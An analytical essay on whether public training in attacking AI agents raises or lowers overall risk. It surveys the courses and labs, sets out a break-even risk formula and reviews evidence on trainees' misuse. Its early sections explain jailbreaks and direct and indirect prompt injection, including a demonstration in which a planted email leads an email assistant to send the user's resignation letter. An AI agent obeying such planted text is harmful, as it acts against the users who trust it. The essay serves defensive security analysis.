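# Does Public Training in Attacking AI Agents Raise or Lower Overall Risk?

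## What is taught, to whom, and what an attack on an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code editor. A language model on its own only produces text, but an agent asked to plan a trip may also buy a ticket with the user's card. Offensive training means using courses, practice labs or competitions to teach people how to make AI agents break their rules or act against their users. In 2025 and 2026, software companies, security schools, conferences and open-source projects all offered such training, some of it free and open to anyone.

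The argument for such training, an old one in computer security, is that people who understand attacks build better defences. *Introducing the SpecterOps Tradecraft Academy* (Chiles, 2026) gives this as the founding idea of SpecterOps, an American security firm that tests clients' systems and runs courses. The worry is that someone who has learned to hijack an agent in a classroom can also hijack one without permission.

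### How text can take over an agent

Agents now browse the web, use a user's data from other applications and buy things on the user's behalf, as OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes. They read a great deal of text that the user didn't write, including web pages, shared documents and emails from strangers, and any of it may contain instructions.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this matters more for language models than for older software. A database engine treats commands and stored data differently, and programmers can enforce the difference. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all of it. Nothing in that process marks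 some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour the real instructions or by labelling outside text as data, but David C doubts that anyone will ever completely separate instructions from data in a language model.

The telephone network once had a similar flaw. Voices and control signals shared a line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could control the exchange. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that AT&T fixed this only by redesigning its switches to carry control signals on a separate channel. Developers can't do the same for language models, which have no second channel for commands.

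The damage an attack can do depends on the agent's tools. OpenAI breaks an attack into a "source", which is a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An agent that can send mail, follow links or move files has many more sinks than a chatbot without tools. David C advises developers to plan as if the attacker had direct access to every tool the agent can call.

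### Jailbreaks, direct injection and indirect injection

Suppose an office worker has an AI assistant that reads and answers email. The employer has given it a few standing rules, including one to keep next year's holiday rota confidential.

In a jailbreak, the worker words a request so that the model produces something its maker trained it to refuse. In direct prompt injection, the worker types a message that overrides the employer's rules and gets the assistant to reveal the rota. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider with no access to the assistant sends the worker an email with instructions buried in it. When the worker later asks for an out-of-office reply, the assistant finds the email in the inbox and sends the chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI produced this result in an internal demonstration, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*.

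The user is the attacker in the first two cases and the victim in the third. The victim may never see the attack, because the planted text can be invisible to a human reader (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI compares the method to phishing, with the model in the place of the person who falls for the email.

The US standards agency NIST classifies jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection, which the software developer Simon Willison calls a misclassification. Courses usually teach both jailbreaking and indirect injection, but the distinction is useful here because the harms differ. A jailbreak mostly gives the user something they wanted, while an indirect injection makes an agent act against someone who trusted it.

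OWASP's ranking of software risks helps explain the demand for this training. In August 2026 the non-profit foundation put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications for the third year running. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent injection, so few clear-cut cases reach a public database. That may be right, but there would also be few recorded cases if few criminals used the attack.

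### What offensive training is not

Training people to attack AI agents is different from training AI models to attack. OpenAI has built an automated attacker that learns by trial and error to hijack its browsing agent, and The Decoder reports that the company then retrains the agent against the attacks that work. OpenAI controls the model that learns these skills, whereas a person who learns them in a course can use them for any employer or against any target. SpecterOps does both kinds of work, teaching people and selling simulated corporate networks for measuring how well AI models hack. Automated attackers may in time take over some of the work that courses prepare people for. HLRS, the Stuttgart computing centre, has scheduled a two-hour online session for small firms, *Making Waves with AI Agents*, for 8 December 2026. It includes a talk on using attacker models to probe a company's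 agents inside a closed environment, on the grounds that a firm can't give a crowd of human hackers access to sensitive data.

A researcher who publishes a single vulnerability reveals one weakness in one product, and the information becomes much less useful to attackers once the maker ships a fix. OpenAI describes its work on the Atlas browser as a fast loop in which staff discover an attack and then release a mitigation. A course, by contrast, teaches a way of looking for weaknesses, which remains useful after any particular fix.

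Red teaming is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. In private red teaming, a client names the system, gives permission and receives the findings, all under contract. SpecterOps (2026) announced in November that it would help corporate customers do authorised testing with OpenAI's specialised cyber models. A contracted tester may have had the same lessons as a student on a public course, but the student has no client, and once the course ends no contract limits where the student uses the skill.

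### Who teaches it, and on what terms

Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming 101* is a free series of ten videos for security staff, engineers and business leaders. Four teach attacks, including one on direct injection and one on indirect injection. Three more show how to automate attacks with Microsoft's open-source testing tool, and one covers defence. Microsoft first used the accompanying exercises, *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs*, in a course at the Black Hat USA conference in 2024 and now makes them available to anyone. Three of the twelve exercises use a mock web page to practise indirect injection. In the other nine, the student uses conversation to get a chatbot to reveal a secret or produce content it should refuse, so most of the practice is on chatbots rather than agents.

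SpecterOps's course, *Adversary Intelligence: LLM Tradecraft*, comes closer to agents. Its three areas are attacking AI systems, building and assessing them, and using AI for defensive work such as threat modelling. Students also get 30 days' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Chiles had promised the course in July 2026, when the firm opened its online academy with three free courses on other subjects. *Introducing Adversary Intelligence* (Schroeder, 2026) announced the launch on 30 September, and two weeks later *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was a partner. OpenAI counts the course as part of its Daybreak Defence Network, the partner side of a programme that OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes as a way to give defenders access to frontier models. A leading developer is therefore helping to teach attacks on the class of product it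 sells, which suggests that it expects to gain more from trained defenders than it loses to trained attackers. OpenAI has offered no measurement to support this commercial judgement.

Established security schools sell longer courses. SANS's *SEC411* is mainly about defence, with some attack exercises, and SANS has another course that centres on attack. The training company OffSec offers a certificate in attacking AI systems. The reseller Applied Technology Academy lists it at $2,749 for a year's access and two exam attempts, and recommends solid experience of offensive security first. Antisyphon Training's *Attacking and Defending AI* assumes no prior knowledge, and in March 2026 Antisyphon ran a four-hour online workshop on similar material for $25. Caltech sells company teams a two-day programme with attack exercises on the first day and defence on the second. The US government's cybersecurity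 agency, CISA, lists a course in "advanced prompt hacking" in its training catalogue.

Conference workshops tend to be short and intensive. NorthSec's *AI SecureOps*, a two-day course at a security conference in Montreal in May 2026, teaches attack alongside defence in most of its syllabus and includes five exercises specifically on agents. NorthSec rates it as suitable for beginners and lists product managers and company founders among its intended participants. Participants must be able to run Python code and have some familiarity with common AI applications. They keep access to the practice environment for a year. The conference's page lists no price, but two-day courses at Wild West Hackin' Fest, a comparable event, cost between $725 and $1,850.

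Other practice labs are deliberately vulnerable, so learners can attack them without touching anyone's real system. AI Security Consortium's *Announcing AI Goat v2.0* (2026) describes an open-source example that runs on the learner's own computer. In October 2026 it grew from 17 exercises, all on a chatbot, to 46, and it now includes a shopping agent with memory and tools. In the final exercise, a planted product review takes over that agent, and the learner then replays the attack with two levels of protection. This teaches defence unusually directly, because the learner sees which safeguard stops an attack that had just worked. The lab's creators also teach at conferences, with sessions listed for Kochi in October and DEF CON's Middle East event in November.

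| Training | Who it is for | Price | Length | Is defence taught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft video series and labs | Anyone | Free, but lab users need their own account for Microsoft's AI models | Ten episodes, twelve exercises, at the student's own pace | One episode in ten |
| SpecterOps with OpenAI | Security practitioners | None given in Lagonsin's report | Eight hours of material, 30 days' access | Yes |
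| SANS SEC411 | Security professionals with practical experience | $1,750 | 24 hours | Yes, the main subject |
| NorthSec workshop | Beginners who can run Python | None given | Two days | Yes |
| AI Goat | Anyone | Free | 46 exercises, at the learner's own pace | Yes, at three levels |

In an open competition, an organiser sets up an agent, invites the public to break it and counts the successes. There is no syllabus, and entrants learn by trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants in a recent competition that the testing company Gray Swan AI ran in two waves. Smaller organisers can also attract many entrants. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which a developer, Fernando Irarrázaval, invited the public to email an AI assistant and try to extract a secret from it. Entry required nothing else, and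 about 2,000 people tried, all without success. These competitions don't teach entrants how to defend agents, although the organisers may learn a good deal about defence.

Those two counts are almost the only figures on how many people the training reaches. Microsoft's and NorthSec's course pages give no enrolment numbers, and neither does Lagonsin's report on the SpecterOps course. When a lab runs on a private computer, even its maker can't know who finished the exercises. The evidence does show that offensive training is easy to enter, but claims that it is producing large numbers of attackers or defenders rest on that ease of entry, not on any count of graduates.

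The entry terms don't sort people by intent either. Microsoft's labs are open to all, and a price or a recommendation of prior experience selects only for money and skill. Someone who has practised on a mock shopping agent can use the same lesson to find a weakness in an employer's product or to send a planted email to a stranger's assistant, and the teacher usually can't tell which a student will do. So the question is whether teaching these attacks in public prevents more harm than it makes possible.

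## What it means for training to raise or lower aggregate risk

Comparing the harm that training prevents with the harm it makes possible takes a common measure. Aggregate risk is the expected harm from all attacks on AI agents over a stated period, summed over all attackers and victims. It is the product of three quantities:

R = A · p · h

A is the number of attempted attacks in the period, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the mean harm from a successful attack. Training raises aggregate risk if R is higher with the training than it would have been without it.

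Security analysts have long calculated risk this way. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Model* (2025), a standard for measuring security risk, defines risk as the probable frequency and size of future loss. The Center for Internet Security's *FAIR* explains that the method splits frequency into the number of attempts and the share of attempts that end in a loss. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the same factors for criminal use of AI models and subtracts the harm that criminals would have done without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) also splits attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, which is useful here because a course can change the number of attackers.

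### The attempts that training adds

Suppose N people take public training, and a share m of them (the misuse rate) go on to attack without authorisation. Some of these misusers would have learned the skill anyway, from a forum or a friend. Call their share c. If each of the others makes a attempts in the period, training adds

ΔA = N · m · (1 − c) · a

attempts. The term c stands for counterfactual possession, and without it every crime by a former student would count against the course. Writers on open AI models make the same allowance. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) judges a model by the risk it adds to what people could already do, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) puts that added risk at close to nothing when the same capability is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere.

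The value of c depends on how much training we imagine removing. If a single course closed, most of its students could take another, so c for that course is close to 1. If all public training closed, fewer students would find a substitute, so c would be lower. The second case is the right comparison for judging public training as a whole. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) similarly advises researchers to ask what they would want their whole field to publish.

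### The break-even condition

Training also produces people who find weaknesses, and fixing those weaknesses makes attacks less likely to succeed. Let r be the fraction by which the chance of success falls for all attacks, including the new ones. If r is 5%, an attack that used to work 20 times in 100 now works 19 times.

The new attackers may also be better or worse than the average attacker. Let k be the expected harm from one of their attempts divided by the expected harm from an average attempt. A k of 10 could mean that they succeed ten times as often, or that they succeed twice as often and do five times the damage. With training, aggregate risk becomes

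R′ = (A + k · ΔA) · p(1 − r) · h

Training lowers aggregate risk when R′ is less than R. Both sides contain p and h, which cancel and leave (1 + k · ΔA/A)(1 − r) < 1. Rearranged, this is the break-even condition:

k · ΔA/A < r/(1 − r)

The left side is the growth in attacks, weighted by how effective the new ones are. The right side is close to r when r is small. Roughly, training lowers aggregate risk if it cuts the success rate of all attacks by a larger percentage than it increases their number.

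Cancelling h helps because estimates of harm are poor even in fields with long records. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000,000 attempts a year and 10,000 trainees. Suppose also that 1% of the trainees turn to misuse, half of those would have learned anyway, and the other half make 200 attempts each. That gives 50 new attackers and 10,000 new attempts, or 1% of the existing total. If the new attempts are no more effective than average, r must exceed about 1%. If they are ten times as effective, r must exceed about 9%. The table changes one other input at a time.

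| Invented case | New attempts | k | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attackers of average effectiveness | 10,000 | 1 | 1.0% |
| New attackers ten times as effective | 10,000 | 10 | 9.1% |
| As above, but 90% of misusers would have learned anyway | 2,000 | 10 | 2.0% |
| As above, but with a misuse rate of 0.1% and c back at 50% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| As above, but with a misuse rate of 1% and 2,000 attempts each | 100,000 | 10 | 50% |

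The last row describes attackers who automate. Unlike m and c, which are shares and can't exceed 1, a has no upper limit, so a few people with good tools could outweigh everyone else in the calculation. Experts also find this kind of number the hardest to estimate. When Murray and colleagues asked nine security specialists how much AI would help attackers, the answers varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, than for probabilities.

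Evidence on existing attacks makes a k of 10 plausible. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 12,000 instructions planted for AI systems. When cases from two other sources were included, 95% followed one of 54 templates. When 13 models summarised pages containing such instructions, they obeyed at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when the page kept its structure. If the average attempt works 1% of the time, someone whose attempts work half the time has a k of 50, before counting any difference in damage. With the invented numbers, r would then have to exceed 33%.

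These counts are a poor measure of A. Thousands of agents may read one planted page while none reads another, and a web search doesn't cover email. Many of the instructions were site owners' attempts to protect their content or detect bots. Google ran a similar search and found mostly pranks and experiments, although malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If A keeps growing for reasons unrelated to training, the break-even condition becomes easier to meet, because a given group of trained attackers makes up a smaller share of the total.

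The formula doesn't count the harm a course may do by improving the skills of misusers who would have learned anyway. The invented example has 50 such people, whose 10,000 attempts are already included in A. If training doubled the effectiveness of those attempts, it would add as much harm as another 10,000 average attempts, and at k = 1 the required r would rise from 1% to 2%.

Averages can also mislead. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, warned that such formulas, then used to protect American infrastructure from terrorists, can fail to direct money to where it reduces risk most. Suppose 900,000 crude attempts succeed once in a thousand tries, with each success costing $100, while 100,000 skilled attempts succeed once in ten, with each success costing $1,000. A fix that stopped every crude attack would prevent 8% of the successes but less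 than 1% of the harm. A course could therefore lead to many blocked attacks and hardly change R. So r has to measure the fall in harm, and the fall in successful attacks is only a proxy for it.

### Why it matters where a fix is deployed

The 50 new attackers in the example add 1% to the number of attempts, and 100 would add 2%. Each attacker's contribution is limited by that person's time and tools, but a fix also stops attacks by people who never took a course. One trainee who reports a weakness in a widely used agent could, in principle, prevent more harm than all 50 attackers cause.

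This works best when one company controls the agent. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated tools, outside researchers it rewards, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is a duplicate, and add it to a central catalogue. They can block an urgent attack by changing a configuration, and later use variants of it to retrain the defences. Because Google runs the service, its users don't have to install anything.

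Many other agents can't be updated centrally. A company may build its own agent on a model it has downloaded, and a developer who has released an open model can't recall the copies, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* points out. Each operator has to hear of a weakness, understand it and act. If a fix cuts attack success by 20% wherever operators install it, but only 40% of attacks meet an updated agent, r is 8%. That would be too little to offset the attackers in the example, who are ten times as effective, although the same fix would be more than enough if every operator installed it.

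Even the 8% figure holds only if attackers don't change targets. If they can tell which agents are out of date, they will switch to those, and r shrinks further. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares systems whose safety depends on everyone's combined effort with systems that are only as safe as their weakest part. Adding people makes the first kind more reliable and the second kind less so. Anderson and Moore write in *The Economics of Information Security* that software contains both: testing benefits from the sum of everyone's efforts, while a single careless programmer can introduce a flaw. On this view, trainees who look for weaknesses add to the combined effort, but where every operator must install the fix, attackers can still target the slowest ones.

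Varian also models a contest between a defender and an attacker. The attacker gives up if protection takes little effort relative to the losses it prevents and attacking takes a lot of effort relative to the gain. A central fix can bring this about because the effort of making it is spread over all users. A would then fall along with p, and the effect of training on risk would be more favorable than the break-even condition suggests. But an attacker who can try again with almost no effort may try more often instead.

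The fixes also have to cover new kinds of attack. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods that neither had seen. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 of 40 for the other. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute it at least partly to repetition, because a tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it in new words.

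People who have taken similar courses might repeat one another in the same way, though the experiment didn't test people. If they do, the benefit of training levels off while the number of attackers keeps growing. Suppose the first 10,000 trainees cut success by 3%, and the next 10,000 bring the total cut to only 3.5%. At k = 1, the first group lowers aggregate risk by about 2.0%, but both groups together lower it by only 1.6%. Adding the second group therefore raises risk, even though training as a whole still lowers it. Someone deciding whether to open another course needs to know the effect of the additional trainees.

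### Hard cases for the definition

A tiny chance of a disaster can add as much to expected harm as a large number of small losses. Suppose an average attack succeeds 1% of the time and costs $1,000, so that R is $10 million a year. Training with k = 1 and r = 2% would save about $100,000. Suppose the training also creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that a former student causes a $2 billion disaster. That adds $200,000 in expected harm, so the training raises aggregate risk, even though the records would show only the saving in almost every year.

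Some people would object to the exchange itself because they think a society should accept many small losses to avoid one it can't recover from. California's frontier AI law, SB-53, leans this way, since its $1 billion damage threshold applies to a single incident and not to a year's total, as Anterola and colleagues note. The definition of R can't settle that disagreement, so it is safest to calculate R and ask separately whether training makes a disaster more likely, especially where agents control something more dangerous than online shopping.

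Training can raise risk before it lowers it, because a student can misuse a lesson the same evening, while a fix may take months. Suppose training adds 10% to effective attacks from the start, and fixes cut their success by 12% from the second year. Compared with no training, harm is 10% higher in the first year and about 3% lower in each later year, so total harm doesn't fall below the no-training level until the fifth year. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, reach a similar result in simple models where investment on both sides first favours attack and then defence. Gavish warns that indirect injection can't be solved permanently, and if the fixes in this example stopped working after the third year, total harm would stay higher than without training.

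Any claim that training raises or lowers risk needs to state the period it covers. Almost any course would appear to raise risk if judged over a few months, and a twenty-year estimate would rest on guesses about agents that nobody has built. A period of two to five years gives the makers of agents time to respond, and the claim can still be checked against events.

Some protection only moves harm to other victims. If a bank trains its staff and secures its agent, and attackers then cause the same losses at a small charity instead, the bank's records would show a success even though R hasn't changed. Evidence from companies that report fewer attacks after training therefore calls for caution, because their figures leave out harm to other victims, which R includes.

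The same sum doesn't account for who bears the loss, so a $5,000 theft from a pensioner counts as much as a $5,000 theft from an airline. A measure in dollars also leaves out distress and lost privacy unless someone assigns them a dollar value. Murray and colleagues chose dollars for simplicity but acknowledged that cyberattacks can do psychological and physical harm. Because R covers only attacks on AI agents, it rises when a fraudster switches from card theft to hijacking shopping agents, even if the total amount of fraud stays the same.

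### The premises on each side

The argument that training raises aggregate risk needs four premises:

- Some trainees misuse the skill. If none do, m is zero and training adds no attacks.
- They would not have had the skill otherwise. If every misuser would have learned it anyway, c is 1.
- Training makes them more effective. A student who ends the course no better than someone copying an old attack from a forum adds little. This premise is about uplift, which is different from k: a talented programmer may have a high k and owe none of it to the course.
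- The skill is worth using. Attackers have other ways to steal, and if phishing or stolen passwords pay better, a will be small even among people who could hijack an agent.

The argument that training lowers aggregate risk needs three:

- Trainees find weaknesses. Only those that makers would otherwise have missed, or found later, count towards r. This is the same allowance that c makes for attackers, and it grows in importance as companies use automated attackers of their own.
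- Weaknesses can be fixed. A fix has to stop more than the exact attack that someone reported, or attackers will get past it by rewording.
- Fixes spread. They have to reach the agents that people actually attack.

The effects of the protective steps multiply, so moderate success at each step can still produce a small overall effect. If trainees find weaknesses that account for 30% of all harm, fixes remove half of that harm where operators install them, and those fixes reach 60% of attacks, r is 9%. That is nine times the value needed in the example if new attackers are of average effectiveness, and just short of the value needed if they are ten times as effective.

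## Whether people taught to attack go on to offend: evidence from security education

The argument that public training raises overall risk assumes that some trainees will misuse the skill. Courses on attacking AI agents are too new for anyone to have followed their graduates for long. But universities have taught students to attack ordinary computers and networks for more than twenty years, and a few teachers and criminologists have studied how people with such skills behave. Based on their work, some students probably try out attacks without permission, but it is much less clear how many go on to commit serious crimes.

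### Attacks on a campus network

The most direct evidence comes from Trabelsi (2011), a teacher at United Arab Emirates University. *Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks* describes a class that learned to attack ARP, the protocol that computers on a local network use to find one another. An attacker who sends false ARP messages can redirect a victim's traffic and read it or cut it off. The students practised on an isolated laboratory network, but each time they did, the number of malicious ARP packets from students' laptops on the university's own network rose considerably.

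Five years later, in *Ethical hacking in information security curricula* (2016), Trabelsi and McCoey concluded from student surveys and logs of students' malicious activity that attack labs carry "potentially a high risk of inappropriate and illegal behavior". A 2021 book chapter, *Teaching Offensive Lab Skills*, reports the same pattern in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent support.

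These logs suggest that teaching an attack in an isolated lab doesn't stop students from using it elsewhere. But the rise in packets doesn't show what share of students did so. The attack works by sending false messages repeatedly, so one student who left a tool running for an afternoon could send more packets than twenty who each tried it briefly. The traffic also doesn't show intent, since two roommates testing each other's laptops by agreement would look the same as a student spying on a stranger.

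The ARP packet count could also understate the problem, because it leaves out every other kind of attack and anything students do on a home network. Campus records also can't show whether a student lost interest within a week or was still attacking people five years later.

Students who choose a hacking class may already be curious about hacking, and might have experimented anyway. That could explain a high level of malicious traffic, but it doesn't easily explain why the traffic rose with each practice session. The timing suggests that the lessons prompted the attempts, or at least brought them forward. A harder objection to answer is that students may only have switched methods. Someone who guessed passwords in September and tried ARP attacks in October would add to the packet count without committing any more offences. To rule that out, researchers would need records of other attacks and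 a similar comparison class without the labs.

### What IT students admit to

Surveys can reveal behaviour that a campus network doesn't record. In *Understanding cybercriminal behaviour among young people*, Weulen Kranenbarg, Van der Toolen and Weerman (2022) surveyed Dutch students aged 12 to 25 who were taking computing courses, because they expected a high rate of offending in this group. In each of two rounds, they asked about the previous three months. About half of the students admitted to at least one cyber-dependent offence, one that is impossible without a computer.

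| Offence in the previous three months | First round (892 students) | Second round (about 807 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Any cyber-dependent offence | 51.1% | 45.4% |
| Hacking by guessing a password | 24.8% | 23.6% |
| Hacking with exploits | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| Hacking with technical applications | 11.5% | 10.9% |
| Using malware | 5.3% | 4.7% |

Some of these acts were probably trivial, such as getting into a friend's account as a joke. But more than one student in ten admitted to hacking with exploits, a more technical offence that is closer to what an attack course teaches.

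This doesn't show that computing courses cause offending, because the researchers had no comparison group of students on other courses. They cite an earlier Dutch estimate that 31% of young people in general had committed a cyber-offence within a year. The computing students' rate looks higher, and over a shorter period, but the two surveys may not have asked about the same acts.

Students who knew more about computers reported more cyber-dependent offences. This may be because skill leads to misuse, but the same result would appear if teenagers gained their skill by hacking. Students who felt that their computing lessons challenged them and taught them new skills were not significantly more likely to report such offences, which is weak evidence against the lessons being a cause. Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues also cite a 2017 finding by the UK's National Crime Agency that many cyber-offenders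 start young. Many may therefore have begun before they were old enough to take a professional course.

VU Amsterdam's *ICT students exhibit both positive and negative online behaviour* (2022) describes how students who committed online offences were often the same ones who solved other people's computer problems or reported security weaknesses. The same trainee could therefore carry out some attacks and help prevent others. This would make screening difficult, because a school that rejected everyone with a history of rule-breaking might also lose some of the students most likely to report weaknesses.

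### What police records add

Police records cover people who came to the authorities' attention, so they are less likely to include pranks. *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues, 2018) examines adults whom the Dutch police suspected of crimes between 2000 and 2012. The police suspected 870 people of a cyber-dependent crime and more than 1.1 million of other, "traditional" crimes. More than half of the cybercrime suspects had also been suspected of a traditional crime.

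The researchers compared each person's years in an IT job or on an IT course with the same person's other years. This controls for lasting traits, such as a fascination with hacking, and so removes much of the self-selection bias. People's odds of becoming a cybercrime suspect were 14% higher in years when they worked in IT than in years without a job, and 6% higher in years when they studied IT than in years outside education. Neither difference was statistically significant.

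The reported standard errors are large enough that IT work could do anything from reducing the odds by about 30% to raising them by more than 80%, and IT education anything from halving them to more than doubling them. The researchers give some weight to the increases because their data cover every registered suspect rather than a sample, but with so few cybercrime suspects, chance could still produce differences of this size.

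The results for traditional crime were clearer. IT work reduced the odds of offending by 11% and IT education by 12%. Criminologists would expect this, since a job or a course fills people's time and gives them something to lose. The researchers suggest that computing jobs and courses may offset this benefit for cybercrime by providing opportunities to commit it. Their data couldn't confirm this, because the effects on the two kinds of crime didn't differ significantly.

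This method could also miss delayed misuse. If someone studied computing in 2003 and used the skill to commit a crime in 2007, the study would count the crime in a year outside education, making education look safer. Most IT workers and students have also never been taught to attack systems. The study is therefore better evidence against a large, immediate effect of technical education in general than against a lasting effect of attack training.

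Cybercrime was more clearly linked to home life than to work or study. People's odds of becoming a cybercrime suspect were 31% lower in years when they lived with a partner than in years when they lived alone, and 46% lower when they lived with a partner and a child. In the student survey, older students reported fewer offences. The same course may therefore have a lower misuse rate among working professionals than among teenagers.

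### Why criminal cases can't give a misuse rate

Some technically trained people do become involved in crime. Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues cite Dutch case studies showing that criminal organisations may approach IT workers or students for help with the technical part of a crime. They also cite several researchers who argue that employees commit many of the cybercrimes against businesses. But an employee who steals data with a valid company password may need no attack training, so such crimes aren't necessarily evidence that courses lead to offending.

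A security professional's conviction would show that training didn't prevent that crime, but estimating how common such crimes are also requires knowing how many people were trained. Ten convicted holders of a hacking certificate would be 1% of all holders if 1,000 people had it, but 0.001% if a million did. Enrolment figures for attack courses are scarce, so it's usually impossible to calculate a rate from a list of cases.

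The number of convictions is also a poor measure of the number of offenders. The Dutch police suspected 870 adults of cyber-dependent crimes from 2000 to 2012, whereas 456 students in a single survey admitted to such offences within three months. The survey came later and included people under 18, and many of the students' offences were minor, but the contrast shows that a count based on police action could miss many offenders, including those whose unauthorised attacks nobody noticed.

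### Which misuse rates remain possible

The rate of misuse among people taught to attack depends on what counts as misuse. If any unauthorised attempt counts, however minor, a rate of zero is very unlikely, and the evidence doesn't rule out rates in the tens of per cent. If only serious crime counts, the evidence can't distinguish a rate of 0.01% from one of 1%, or even 5%. The 1% in the earlier invented example is possible, but no study establishes it.

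The evidence counts against the idea that most trainees become serious attackers. About 95% of the Dutch students, a group the researchers chose for its high risk, said they had not used malware in the previous three months. Some may have lied, and others may offend later, but lying or later offending would have to be very common for a majority to be offenders.

Estimates of harm based on these rates have to keep the two definitions apart. A rate based on a broad definition of misuse has to be multiplied by the average harm of the acts it covers, which is small because most of them are minor. Multiplying the 16% who reported hacking with exploits in the first round by the cost of a major bank fraud would overstate the harm.

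Small studies can't narrow the range for serious crime much further. If a researcher followed a group of graduates and found no offenders, the true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the size of the group, at the 95% confidence level. For 110 graduates, the upper limit would be about 2.7%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the researcher would need to follow about 3,000 graduates and find no offenders. These figures assume the researcher would detect every offender. If each offender had only a one-in-twenty chance of being detected, the researcher would need about 60,000 graduates.

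Showing that the course caused the offences would be harder still, because some people without the training offend too. Suppose 1% of untrained people and 2% of trained people commit a serious offence. A study would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every offence were recorded correctly.

These studies also do not show whether attacks on AI agents would follow the same pattern. Attacks written in ordinary sentences are easier to try than attacks that require knowledge of networks, which could raise the misuse rate. But many of the existing courses are for adults with security jobs, who have more to lose than a seventeen-year-old student.

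### Whether attack practice makes better defenders

Teachers accept some risk of misuse because they expect attack practice to produce better defenders. Mink (2009) tested this expectation experimentally in *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit*, a German doctoral thesis comparing ways of teaching security. More than 100 people applied for two free-standing courses at RWTH Aachen University in March 2007, and about 40 students took part. Mink divided them by their score on a written test, then randomly assigned them to an attack-based or a defence-based course.

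Each course lasted three days and had the same lectures, but the exercises differed. In one unit, for example, the attack group practised removing traces of a break-in, while the defence group practised finding them. At the end, every student had to secure a computer with twelve planted weaknesses and complete three further tasks, for a maximum score of 15.

The attack group averaged 6.11 points and the defence group 5.70. If the two courses were equally effective, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time (p = 0.53). Mink's confidence intervals are consistent with a true difference anywhere from about 0.9 points in favour of the defence course to 1.7 points in favour of the attack course. Attack practice may therefore have a useful advantage, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

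Prior knowledge may have affected the result. Among students who already knew a lot about security, the attack group scored 6.82 and the defence group 5.96. Among beginners, the two groups scored almost the same, at 5.41 and 5.45. Each of these four groups had only about ten students, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

The written test results were more encouraging. The attack group raised its average score by 44% over the three days, against 28% for the defence group. Beginners also seemed to benefit on this test, with their average rising from 13.2 to 26.0 points out of 41 on the attack course and from 14.0 to 23.1 on the defence course. Afterwards, 36% of the attack group considered their own computers insecure, compared with 14% of the defence group. Mink applied significance tests only to the practical exercise, so the written results are only suggestive. The practical exercise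 is also closer to a defender's job than a measure of knowledge and concern is.

The two courses differed less than their names suggest, because many tools serve both attackers and administrators and Mink couldn't devise separate exercises for every subject. The defence group also cracked passwords and scanned networks, and both groups did the same exercises on firewalls and web applications. The experiment therefore compared more attack practice with less, and could not show any benefit of having some rather than none. Mink ran the study again in 2008, but reported only the first run in the thesis and called for more data.

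Other evidence is favourable but weak. Trabelsi reports that students' overall performance improved after the attack labs. Dalgaard, Janssen and colleagues (2023) tested a platform that teaches ordinary users how attackers break into systems. They tested it with 34 people and describe the results as promising for motivating users to follow security policies. Following a policy is useful, but it is very different from finding an unknown weakness in an AI agent.

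### The dispute among teachers

Ramezanifarkhani, who teaches cybersecurity at Kristiania in Norway, argues against teaching beginners to attack systems in *Why we should not teach hacking to IT bachelor students*. Ramezanifarkhani thinks that bachelor's students lack the technical foundation and maturity to understand what makes hacking ethical. A course could therefore leave them eager to break into systems, with little sense of the limits. As enrolment grows, more people will have that attitude, and many of them will never work as authorised testers. Ramezanifarkhani compares such courses to teaching surgery in the first year of medical school.

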